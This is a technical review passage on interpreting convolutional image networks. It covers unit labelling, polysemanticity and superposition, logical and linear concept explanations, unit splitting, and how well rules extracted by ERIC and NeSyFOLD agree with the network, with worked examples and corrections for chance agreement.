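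Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the outputs of all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise scenes. When they ran Network Dissection on the rotated units, the number of distinct concepts detected by at least one unit had fallen by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle. Classification was unchanged because the rest of the network can undo the rotation before it continues.

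This is the best evidence for labelling single units. The probing images and vocabulary were the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain why the original units matched so many concepts. A plausible cause is the step that replaces negative totals with zero. It acts on each unit separately, so a network can set one unit to zero more easily than one particular mixture of units.

The experiment does not show that each unit holds only one concept. A unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues kept only the top one, so a unit that responds equally to crowds and to snow counts as one detector. The 80% drop could occur even if every original unit held three concepts and the rotated units held many more. The experiment also compared single units with random mixtures, so carefully chosen mixtures might still match concepts better than single units do.

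### Concepts that involve many units

A layer with a few hundred units may have to represent thousands of objects, parts, textures and colours, which is a reason to expect concepts to share units. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between units and concepts may be many-to-many.

Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, started from that assumption. They trained AlexNet on 16 kinds of scene and analyzed 800 images with 370 annotated concepts. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they traced the activation back to the pixels that caused it. They then built a set of units for each concept in each image with a greedy search, repeatedly adding the unit that most improved the overlap (intersection over union, IoU) between the traced pixels and the concept's mask. The search stopped when the improvement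 was 0.01 or less. The average IoU was 0.315. In one bedroom image, the bed scored 0.802 and the stairs 0.225.

These scores are weak evidence about whether a concept needs several units. The search used the correct mask to choose the units, and it could choose a different set for each image. Xie and colleagues also did not compare the sets with the best single unit.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single units with weighted combinations of units on held-out images. They used the Broden images to probe an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 concepts, they picked the unit whose active area best matched the concept's masks in the training images. They also learned a weighted sum of all the layer's thresholded feature maps to match the same masks. In a separate test with 1,189 concepts, they predicted only whether the concept was somewhere in the image.

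In the last convolutional layer, the weighted sum did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts at marking the concept's area, and for 88.1% at detecting its presence. Many of the exceptions had too few training images. In the presence test, 103 of the 133 exceptions had 20 or fewer images with the concept. Performance in this test levelled off at around 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. In the area test, it peaked at 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

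The test on held-out images makes it unlikely that the extra weights merely fitted noise. But the area test used only images that contained the concept, so it did not penalise a unit or mixture for also being active on other images. The weighted sums show that the information is present across the layer, but not that the network uses it in that way. Fong and Vedaldi also found that, for 82% of concepts in the last convolutional layer, units that matched the concept well on their own tended to get larger weights in the sum.

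Their test of the opposite relation, many concepts to one unit, is weaker. They counted how often each unit was the best one for a concept. In the first layer, about 15% of units were best for at least 20 concepts in the area test. However, 682 concepts divided among 64 units averages more than ten per unit, so the procedure guarantees sharing. Some shared units may also carry a single concept. One unit in the last convolutional layer was active on sheep, cows and horses, and seemed to respond to the torso of a farm animal.

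In a rule such as "crowd and not grass → street", the hardest part to justify is "not grass". For "dog" and "train", the best single unit had no overlap with the object in many of the images that contained one, often because its activation never reached the threshold. If the same is true of grass, other units may have detected grass even when the grass unit is inactive.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

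A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for such units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They described each unit with a logical formula of up to ten concepts, by a method explained below, and inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic.

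The other 88 show that this judgement depends on the available words. For 28 of them, the formula listed things with no obvious connection, but the images shared a visual pattern. One unit with the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape" responded to vertical rails, which the dataset does not annotate. A reader who saw only the formula would wrongly call the unit polysemantic. A reader who also saw the images could make the same mistake if the unit responded to a property they had never learned to recognise.

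A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept then corresponds to a combination of activations. The table shows an invented layer with two units, u and v, and three concepts. The last three columns are scores that a later layer could compute.

| Image shows | u | v | Crowd: u − v | Grass: v − u | Snow: u + v |
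|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snow | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Crowd and grass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the later layer counts crowd or grass as present when its score is above 0.5, and snow when its score is above 1.3. It then gets each of the first three images right, even though unit u responds to both crowds and snow. On the image with a crowd and grass, it misses both and wrongly detects snow. Superposition therefore works well only if the concepts rarely appear together. Someone labelling units could reasonably name u "crowd" until they saw it respond to a photograph of snow.

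Superposition always produces polysemantic units, but polysemantic units can also arise without it. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations u and v, and represents only two concepts. A crowd gives the activations (1, 0.5), grass gives (0.5, 1), and an image with both gives (1.5, 1.5). Each unit responds to both concepts, but (4u − 2v)/3 is 1 when there is a crowd and 0 when there isn't, whether or not the image shows grass. The rotation experiment is a real example, because it turned units with recognisable concepts into units without them and didn't change how much the layer represented.

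If a layer of 512 units mixes 512 or fewer concepts, 512 well-chosen weighted sums of their activations can separate the concepts completely. But no set of 512 sums is enough for a layer that represents thousands of concepts, and even the right sums will interfere with each other when concepts appear together. A researcher cannot tell which case applies just by finding a polysemantic unit.

### A human comparison of units and learned directions

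If units mix concepts, people should find some weighted combinations of units easier to understand than the units themselves. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with 481 participants. They took 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16, across many layers, and looked for a purer alternative to each.

To find the alternative, they collected the 300 images that activated the unit most strongly and recorded the activations of the unit's whole layer on them. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate these activations as sums of ten patterns. Each pattern is a direction, meaning a fixed set of weights over the layer's units. They kept the direction that was strongest on the most images.

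In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images. They chose which new image belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The task is easy if the strongly activating images share a clear pattern.

| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary contrasts | 78.8% | 83.5% |
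| ResNet-50, contrasts with similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasts with similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers introduced the stricter contrasts because participants in the first experiment could choose correctly by recognizing only the object category. If a unit responds to fish scales, its top images show fish and the contrasting images might show dogs, so participants can pick the fish without noticing the scales. In the later experiments, the contrasting images came from the same or related categories, although Colin and colleagues think this removed only part of the problem.

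All three differences were statistically significant. In both networks, the directions also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, but the trend for single units was weaker and not significant after correction. This matters for rule extraction, which usually starts from the last convolutional layer. The directions were no less important to the networks' outputs than the units they replaced, as measured by how sensitive the class score was to each.

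Even so, participants were right about single units more than three quarters of the time, far above chance. The advantage of 4 to 9 percentage points also came from comparing a whole unit with only one of the ten directions learned from its top images, and a full account of those images would need several. The task tests only whether the images with the strongest activations look alike, so it doesn't show whether a label would be right about images with weaker activations.

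Colin and colleagues also measured how far each direction was concentrated in a single unit, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over the layer) to 1 (one unit only). The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, and they interpret the lower score as more superposition in ResNet-50. But mixing concepts across units would also lower the score, even if there were no more concepts than units.

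### Logical formulas

The most direct way to describe a unit using several concepts is to join them into a formula with "and", "or" and "not". Mu and Andreas find these formulas by beam search. They start with the ten concepts that Network Dissection scores highest, extend each with every other concept and every operator, keep the ten best results, and repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length. They score each formula by IoU, as Network Dissection does for a single concept.

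The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Network Dissection labeled one unit "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts reached 0.12 for the same unit, and one with ten reached 0.17. The longer formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit evidently detects sports grounds in general and the label "bullring" was too narrow.

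But IoU favours long formulas by its construction. Suppose a formula overlaps the unit's active area in I pixels, and the union of the two areas is U pixels. Adding a concept with "or" brings in i active pixels that the formula had missed and e inactive ones. The active pixels were already part of the union, so the new score is

(I + i) / (U + e)

This is higher than I/U whenever i/e is greater than I/U. At an IoU of 0.059, a concept improves the score if it adds 6 active pixels for every 100 inactive ones. Only 0.5% of all pixels are active, so an unrelated concept would add about half an active pixel per 100 inactive ones, and most unrelated concepts fail to improve the score. But with 1,105 concepts to try, some can pass by coincidence or because they tend to appear near what the unit detects. The search also scores formulas on the same images it uses to choose them, so it doesn't penalise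 coincidental matches.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, point out that the best achievable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be arbitrarily long. A high score for a long formula therefore means little unless other measures improve as well. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, checked several such measures for formulas with three concepts:

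| Measure | One concept | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the active area that the label covers | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Share of the label's area where the unit is active | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Share of images fitting the label in which the unit is active on the labelled area | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of activations when only the labelled area is visible | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Two of the measures got worse. La Rosa and colleagues attribute the higher IoU to the length of the formulas. Even with three concepts, the average formula leaves 85% of the unit's active area unexplained.

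There is some evidence that the longer formulas capture real behaviour. Mu and Andreas found that the network classified images more accurately when the active unit had a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31), and this relationship strengthened as they allowed longer formulas. Random additions would be unlikely to have that effect. A more direct test would choose formulas using half of the images and compare short and long ones on the other half.

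Poor search explains only a small part of the low scores. Beam search discards most formulas early, so La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length. It computes upper and lower limits on the IoU that each partial formula could reach, and drops any whose upper limit is below another's lower limit. With up to three concepts, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. But where the two methods disagreed, the optimal formulas raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. The remaining mismatch must come from the vocabulary, the masks, the length limit or the unit itself.

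The optimal search exposed a problem that does not show up in IoU. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room". This suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which has the same IoU but does not suggest this. Before publishing a formula, researchers can check each "not" by counting the images that contain both the concept being restricted and the one being excluded. If there are none, the data do not support that part of the formula.

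### Separate labels for weak and strong activations

Both Network Dissection and the logical formulas describe only a unit's strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues therefore use a clustering algorithm to sort a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then search for a three-concept formula for each range. A faster search makes this practical by finding a formula in under two minutes instead of about an hour.

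The mean IoU over the five ranges was 0.15, almost twice the 0.08 for formulas that describe only the top activations. A breakdown for ResNet-18 shows where the improvement came from. "Default labels" are formulas such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also produced for untrained networks.

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
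| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas fit best for weak activations, where the labels are least meaningful. Weak activations are spread over much of every image, and so is a formula made of common colours, so the two overlap whatever the unit does. In the highest activation range, the IoU was about the same as that of an ordinary formula. The apparent doubling therefore comes mostly from the size of the areas. Using five formulas per unit also makes each unit's description fifteen concepts long.

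Running the method on an untrained network takes little compute, and researchers could test other labelling methods the same way. Any label that appears just as often in the untrained network is no evidence of what the trained network has learned.

The middle activation ranges do contain new concepts. As activation rose, one unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings, and another responded to windmills, then closets, then amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and considered about 85% of them polysemantic across the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found when looking only at the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgements are subjective. The 85% figure may also depend on how an inspector treats the default labels, since "black or blue or grey" is unrelated to almost any object.

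### Weighted sums of concepts

Ranges still treat all activations within a range as equal. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, instead predict the activation itself. To test how much a unit's top images matter, since their own CLIP-Dissect relies on them, they switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each image. The 0.2% of images with the strongest activations accounted for 1.5% of a unit's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Strong activations matter more per image than weak ones, but most of a unit's effect comes from images outside the top few used to label it.

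A linear explanation is a short list of concepts with weights. For an explanation with two concepts, the predicted activation on image x is

s(x) = w₁ P(concept 1 | x) + w₂ P(concept 2 | x)

where P is the probability that the concept is present, taken from annotations or estimated by a model similar to CLIP. The method first fits weights for the whole vocabulary, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. It then builds a list of at most ten concepts, adding one at a time and stopping when the next would improve the prediction too little.

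Oikarinen and Weng fitted the explanations on 70% of the probing images, used 10% to adjust settings and kept 20% for the final test. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real activations on the test images.

| Network and training data | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, annotated concepts | Weighted sum, estimated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
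| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The concepts were chosen without the test images, so additional concepts have to help on new images to produce this improvement, whereas length alone can raise the IoU of a formula. But the table still compares up to ten concepts with one, and a method fitted to all activations with one fitted to the strongest. Comparing explanations of equal length would show how much of the gain comes from the extra concepts. Vocabulary clearly matters too, since the two kinds of weighted sum have the same form and differ only in their concepts and in how they detect them.

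The model that estimated the concepts was also closely related to the one that generated the test predictions, which could have inflated the numbers in the last column. The advantage remained when the researchers tested with a model from a different family.

Even the best results are modest. A correlation of 0.38 means the explanation accounts for about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. In another test on ResNet-50, the researchers replaced a unit's real activation with the predicted one and measured the change in the network's loss. A perfect explanation would score 1, and using the unit's average activation for every image would score 0. The weighted sums averaged 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.022.

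The method is most useful for finding roles that don't show up in a unit's top-activating images. One ResNet-50 unit responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. If a rule named this unit "snow" and gave it a low threshold, the condition would be true for many photographs of dogs. However, a long list of concepts does not prove that a unit is polysemantic. The explanation of this unit begins with snowmobile, ski and sled, which all describe much the same kind of scene.

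### Splitting units or replacing them

Researchers can try to separate a mixed unit into parts that each need only a short description, instead of describing the whole unit at greater length. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) do this in *DUNE* without changing the network's output. Their method relies on the assumption that when two concepts activate the same unit, they do so through different units in the previous layer.

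The method finds which inputs caused each of a unit's strongest activations by multiplying the output of every previous-layer unit by the weight that connects it to the unit. A clustering algorithm then groups activations with similar causes, and each group becomes a new subunit. Each subunit gets the weights of the inputs that dominate its group, and the subunits share the remaining weights equally.

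Suppose a unit computes 2a + 3b + d. Input a is active on pictures of dogs, b on pictures of violins, and d on both. The method would produce two subunits:

dog part = 2a + 0.5d
violin part = 3b + 0.5d

On a dog picture with a = 4, b = 0 and d = 2, the dog part is 9 and the violin part is 1. They add up to 10, the value of the original unit. The equality holds for every image because the weights of the parts add up to the original weights.

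This guarantee covers only agreement with the network. Any division of the weights, even a random one, gives the same exact sum, so the sum is no evidence that the parts correspond to concepts. Bağcı and colleagues tested whether they do separately, mainly on DINOv2, a vision transformer (a type of network that does not rely on convolutions). They compared DUNE with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the layer's activations from a few learned features at a time. The new representations were eight times as large as the original layer.

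| Representation | Coherence of top images | Fit of a single concept to all activations | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The single-concept column is the most informative for labelling. Its score covers weak activations as well as strong ones, and each part gets one concept, just as each original unit does. The improvement from 10.5 to 34.1 therefore cannot come from longer labels on individual parts. But the description of the whole layer becomes much longer, and different units may produce parts for the same concept because the method splits each unit independently.

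DUNE came second to a form of matrix factorisation when three vision-language models judged the coherence of the top images. The factorisation lowered the network's accuracy to 78.3%.

The two autoencoders with coherent features lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3 percentage points when their features replaced the units. The JumpReLU autoencoder preserved accuracy, but its features were less coherent than the original units. Rules extracted from autoencoder features describe the rebuilt network, which differs slightly from the original. An author who uses them should report how often the rebuilt network agrees with the original, as well as how often the rules agree with the rebuilt network.

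DUNE avoids that error, but the published version works only on linear layers and on convolutions that take input from a single position. The road-scene rules depend on units in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which each take input from a three-by-three patch. Bağcı and colleagues describe an earlier method by Hesse and colleagues that can split convolutional units exactly, but it needs class labels and leaves behind a residual unit that nobody can interpret.

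## Extracting logical rules and measuring agreement with the network

Explaining a classifier with named units also requires connecting the units to the classes. A rule program connects them with if-then statements, which an algorithm learns from a table of which units were active on which images. Townsend and colleagues use a decision tree for this in ERIC. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) use rules with exceptions in *NeSyFOLD*, the method that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* presents. Both groups report accuracy, fidelity and program size. Only fidelity compares the program with the network, and a raw fidelity score is easy to misread.

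### ERIC: a decision tree over active units

ERIC starts from a trained VGG16 and its training images. For every image and every unit in the last convolutional layer, it adds up the 49 numbers in the pooled feature map. This sum equals the map's l1 norm (the sum of absolute values) because none of the numbers is negative. The unit counts as active if its norm exceeds the unit's average over the training images. Each image becomes a row of 512 true-or-false values, labelled with the class that the network gave it. Because this label is the network's output and not the true class, the rules are fitted to the network's mistakes too.

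A decision-tree algorithm then looks for the unit that best separates the classes. It measures how mixed a group of images is by its Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. Take an invented set of 300 images, 100 from each class:

| Unit | State | Street | Forest | Desert | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Active | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Crowd | Inactive | 20 | 90 | 100 | 0.58 |
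| Grass | Active | 10 | 20 | 80 | 0.43 |
| Grass | Inactive | 90 | 80 | 20 | 0.59 |

The whole set has an impurity of 0.67. Splitting by the crowd unit lowers the average impurity, weighted by group size, to 0.47, while splitting by the grass unit lowers it only to 0.53. The algorithm therefore splits by crowd first, then repeats the search within each of the two groups. Townsend and colleagues got their best results with a maximum depth of five. They also stop splitting when a branch would hold less than 1% of the images in the group above it. If a final group still contains several classes, the algorithm labels it with the most common one.

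Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is one rule. For example, if the crowd group splits by grass, the path where crowd is active and grass is inactive gives the rule "crowd and not grass → street".

ERIC then simplifies the program. A split can produce two groups with the same majority class, for instance 95% street in one and 60% in the other. In that case, ERIC merges the rules "crowd and grass → street" and "crowd and not grass → street" into "crowd → street". It also combines rules that have the same conditions but different conclusions, which helps when it extracts rules for several layers and the conclusions are units in later layers.

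The 25 road-scene rules have 127 conditions in total and use 33 of the 512 units, so a person had to name only those 33.

### NeSyFOLD: rules with exceptions

NeSyFOLD builds a similar table but passes it to a different learner, FOLD-SE-M. Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, explain the kind of rule it produces with birds. Birds fly, unless they are penguins, unless they are an imaginary kind of super-penguin that can fly. Each "unless" becomes a separate rule for an abnormal case, written ab1, ab2 and so on:

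flies ← bird, not ab1
ab1 ← penguin, not ab2
ab2 ← super-penguin

To learn a rule for "street", the algorithm starts with a rule that covers every image and adds conditions that keep street images and remove others. It scores each candidate condition with this formula, where lower is better:

score = tp × fp ÷ (tp + fp)² + tn × fn ÷ (tn + fn)²

Here tp street images and fp other images meet the condition, while fn street images and tn other images do not. In the invented set above, "crowd" scores 0.19 and "not grass" scores 0.33, so the rule begins with "crowd".

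That rule wrongly covers ten forest images. The algorithm swaps the roles of the two groups and looks for a condition that separates the ten forest images from the 80 street images. If grass does this, the program becomes "street ← crowd, not ab1" and "ab1 ← grass". Repeating the swap can produce exceptions to the exception. One setting limits the ratio of wrongly to correctly covered images before the algorithm turns to exceptions, and another sets the smallest number of images a rule may cover.

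The formula resembles Gini impurity, but it gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Wang and Gupta found that it greatly reduced the number of rules with exceptions compared with an older score, at about the same accuracy. It made almost no difference to ordinary decision trees, and Wang and Gupta do not know why.

Exceptions by themselves also shorten a rule set, as *FOLD-RM* (2022) points out for a related learner. Suppose a rule has three conditions and one exception, and the exception has three conditions. The two rules contain seven conditions, counting "not ab1" in the first rule as one. Without exceptions, the same logic takes three rules of four conditions each, or twelve conditions.

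The order of NeSyFOLD's rules also matters. The interpreter checks them from the top and stops at the first that applies, so a lower rule is used only for images that match none of the rules above it. Quoting a lower rule by itself leaves out part of its meaning. ERIC's rules don't have this problem, because every image follows exactly one path through the tree.

### Labels from segmentation masks

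Padalkar and colleagues name the units automatically with ADE20K, a set of photographs in which annotators have marked the pixels of each object. For each unit in the rules, they take the ten photographs with the largest norms and hide everything outside the unit's active area. For each concept in a photograph they compute

score = visible pixels that show the concept ÷ all visible pixels

They add up each concept's scores over the ten photographs and rescale the totals to sum to 1. The label includes every concept whose score is within a chosen margin of the highest. In their example, a unit scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers. With a margin of 0.1, its label is "cabinets1 door1", which means "cabinets or doors". The numbers in the label distinguish units that share a concept.

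Padalkar and colleagues call the score IoU, but its denominator is the active area rather than the union. In the 16-square example used earlier for Network Dissection, the IoU was 3/10, but NeSyFOLD's score would be 3/5 because three of the five active squares show grass. Grass outside the active area doesn't lower the score, and photographs of grass that leave the unit inactive aren't counted. The score also favors concepts that cover more of the image. If walls fill 40% of a photograph, a unit that is active at random positions will score about 0.4 for "wall".

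### One image from feature maps to class

One of Padalkar and colleagues' example rules gives the class "bathroom" when the bathtub unit is active, the bed unit is inactive and an exception does not apply. The exception and numbers below are invented:

bathroom ← not bed, bathtub, not ab1
ab1 ← sofa, not basin

A photograph passes through the 13 convolutional layers as usual. NeSyFOLD then reduces each pooled feature map to its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of its values. This gives strong responses more weight than ERIC's plain sum does.

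| Unit | Non-zero numbers in the feature map | Norm | Threshold | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | 3, 4, 12 | 13 | 9 | True |
| Bed | 1, 2, 2 | 3 | 7 | False |
| Sofa | 2, 3, 6 | 7 | 5 | True |
| Basin | 2, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | True |

The sofa unit is active, but the basin unit is too, so the exception ab1 is false. All three conditions of the first rule hold, and the program therefore outputs "bathroom". The logic interpreter s(CASP) can print the chain of conditions as a justification for this image.

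This result does not involve the network's three dense layers. To measure fidelity, the researchers classify the photograph with the dense layers and check whether they also output "bathroom".

### How the two methods compare

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on photographs of rooms and roads and on German traffic signs. They could not run ERIC, whose code is proprietary, so they took its results from the papers that introduced and extended it. The size of a program is the total number of conditions in it.

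| Images | Fidelity, ERIC | Fidelity, NeSyFOLD | Accuracy, ERIC | Accuracy, NeSyFOLD | Size, ERIC | Size, NeSyFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 52 | 28 |
| The same and kitchen | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 118 | 49 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | – | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 127 | 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | – | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 176 | 60 |
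| Five kinds of room | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 171 | 131 |
| Ten kinds of room | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 208 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 626 | 418 |

NeSyFOLD is ahead in every comparison, but some of the leads are small. Its lead in fidelity is 0.02 for both five kinds of room and traffic signs, which is less than its variation between runs (0.03 and 0.04, respectively). For ten kinds of room, Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules only from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident, because the network was right only 70% of the time.

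The two methods also explained different networks. Townsend and colleagues trained ERIC's network from scratch, while Padalkar and colleagues started NeSyFOLD's from one trained on ImageNet. On desert roads, driveways and highways, ERIC's network was 83.6% accurate and its rules 75.0%, a loss of 8.6 percentage points. NeSyFOLD's network was 89% accurate and its rules 79%, a loss of 10 points. The higher accuracy of NeSyFOLD's rules on these roads therefore came from a better network, not better extraction.

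The difference in size is much clearer. For the three classes with streets, NeSyFOLD needed about a fifth as many conditions as ERIC. Some of this reduction comes from exceptions, which shorten the rules more than they simplify them, since a reader still has to work through each "unless". The number of units that need labels fell much less, from 33 to 16 for the set with streets, from 57 to 56 for five kinds of room and from 85 to 84 for ten. For bathrooms and bedrooms, it rose from 11 to 16. Padalkar and colleagues got much smaller programs by retraining the network so that each class depends on a few units, but those programs explain the retrained network rather than the original.

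### Rules for chest X-rays

Fidelity has been higher on simpler medical tasks. Ngan, d'Avila Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, used ERIC to explain networks that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They used 400 X-rays for training and 80 for validation, half of them healthy, and allowed at most three conditions per rule. Over repeated runs, average accuracy was 95.4% for the network and 93.6% for the rules, and fidelity was 97.9%.

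To name the units, they took the ten images that activated each unit most strongly and combined the unit's feature maps for those images into one heat map, which they call a fingerprint. The maps can be combined this way because frontal X-rays all have the same layout. They then grouped the fingerprints by the part of the chest each one covered. About two thirds fell into a group with no clear anatomical region.

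They repeated the process for COVID-19 and reached a fidelity of 99.7%. One of the rules was "not MC and NY and not ET → COVID-19". They linked NY and ET to haziness in different parts of the lungs, but MC followed the overall greyness of the image, which has no medical meaning. The COVID-19 images came from one collection and the healthy ones from another, so greyness may only have indicated which collection an image came from. The rule was useful because it exposed this problem. Its high fidelity shows that it closely matches the network's outputs, and a network that relies on a crude shortcut may be especially easy to match with three conditions.

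A later study shows that high fidelity is weak evidence of which units matter. In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023) extracted rules for pleural effusion that used five units and had 98.2% fidelity and 94.5% accuracy. A clinician reviewed the units, removed one that nobody could interpret and two linked to the right collarbone, and added two linked to the areas where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. Accuracy was then 94.8%. A rule based on a single unit, linked to the upper part of the central chest, had 91.8% accuracy.

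The two programs share only two units but classify the images about equally well. The clinician's version is more plausible, but that gives no reason to think the network relies more on the units in that version than on the ones the clinician removed. Many units carry overlapping information about the disease, and a rule learner can use any of them, including units that the network's later layers do not use.

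The figures also seem to come from images used to extract the rules. The 94.8% is a training accuracy, and no whole number out of 80 validation images gives 94.5% or 98.2%. Both percentages are possible with 400 images, if 378 were classified correctly and 393 were agreements. Rules this short cannot encode many individual images, but fidelity on new X-rays could still be lower.

### Correcting fidelity for chance and for accuracy

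Two classifiers sometimes agree by luck. If a network assigns half of its images to each of two classes, a program that guesses at random will match it half the time. The usual correction removes this share:

corrected fidelity = (fidelity − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A corrected score of 0 means the program does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With k equally common classes, chance agreement is 1/k. NeSyFOLD's 0.93 on two classes becomes (0.93 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.86, and its 0.46 on ten becomes (0.46 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.40. The correction matters most when there are few classes. The 0.83 on three kinds of road falls to about 0.75. The 0.75 on 43 traffic signs falls only to about 0.74 if all signs are equally common, so the two corrected results are nearly the same.

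Chance agreement can be much higher when the classes are unequal. It is calculated by multiplying the share of images that the network assigns to each class by the share that the program assigns to it, then adding the products. If a network outputs "healthy" for 95% of X-rays, a program that always outputs "healthy" has a fidelity of 0.95. Chance agreement is also 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so the corrected score is 0. Reporting fidelity separately for each class would also reveal this failure.

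Accuracy also produces agreement. Two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree, even if neither was built to imitate the other. For two classes, the expected agreement between classifiers whose mistakes are unrelated is

(accuracy of the network × accuracy of the rules) + (error rate of the network × error rate of the rules)

The highest possible fidelity is 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. The table shows the results of both formulas for the two-class experiments, including one in which Ngan and colleagues classified faces as male or female.

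| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Expected if mistakes are unrelated | Fidelity | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom or bedroom | 97% | 92% | 89.5% | 93% | 95% |
| Male or female face | 93.0% | 87.3% | 82.1% | 91.1% | 94.3% |
| Pleural effusion, 2022 | 95.4% | 93.6% | 89.6% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Pleural effusion, 2023 | 96.2% | 94.5% | 91.1% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| COVID-19 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100% |

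In both pleural effusion studies, fidelity is almost as high as the accuracies allow, so the rules repeat nearly all of the network's mistakes. This overlap is much better evidence that the rules imitate the network than the raw fidelity score is. For bathrooms and bedrooms, fidelity is only 3.5 points above what two unrelated classifiers would reach. Even that lead is uncertain, because some photographs are hard for any classifier, so separately trained classifiers err together more often than the formula predicts.

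### Matching the class or matching every score

Fidelity depends only on the predicted class, so it is the same whether the network gives "street" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) distinguish three grades of faithfulness in *UFO*. The strictest requires the explanation to match all of the network's output scores on every possible image, which they consider impossible to optimise in practice. The next requires the same match only on a set of probing images, and the lowest requires only the same predicted class on those images. The rule programs above output only a class, so their fidelity is of the lowest grade.

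To see how much the choice of agreement measure matters, they used weighted sums of 16 or 32 concepts to explain a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They trained one set of explanations to match all the network's scores and another to match only its predicted class. When the concepts had continuous values, the average distance from the network's scores on an indoor-or-outdoor task was 0.93 for the first set and 15.08 for the second. On specific scenes, the distances were 2.20 and 23.80. Part of this difference is due to scale, because an explanation trained to match only the class can use scores of any size. Its distance can therefore be large even when it ranks the classes correctly.

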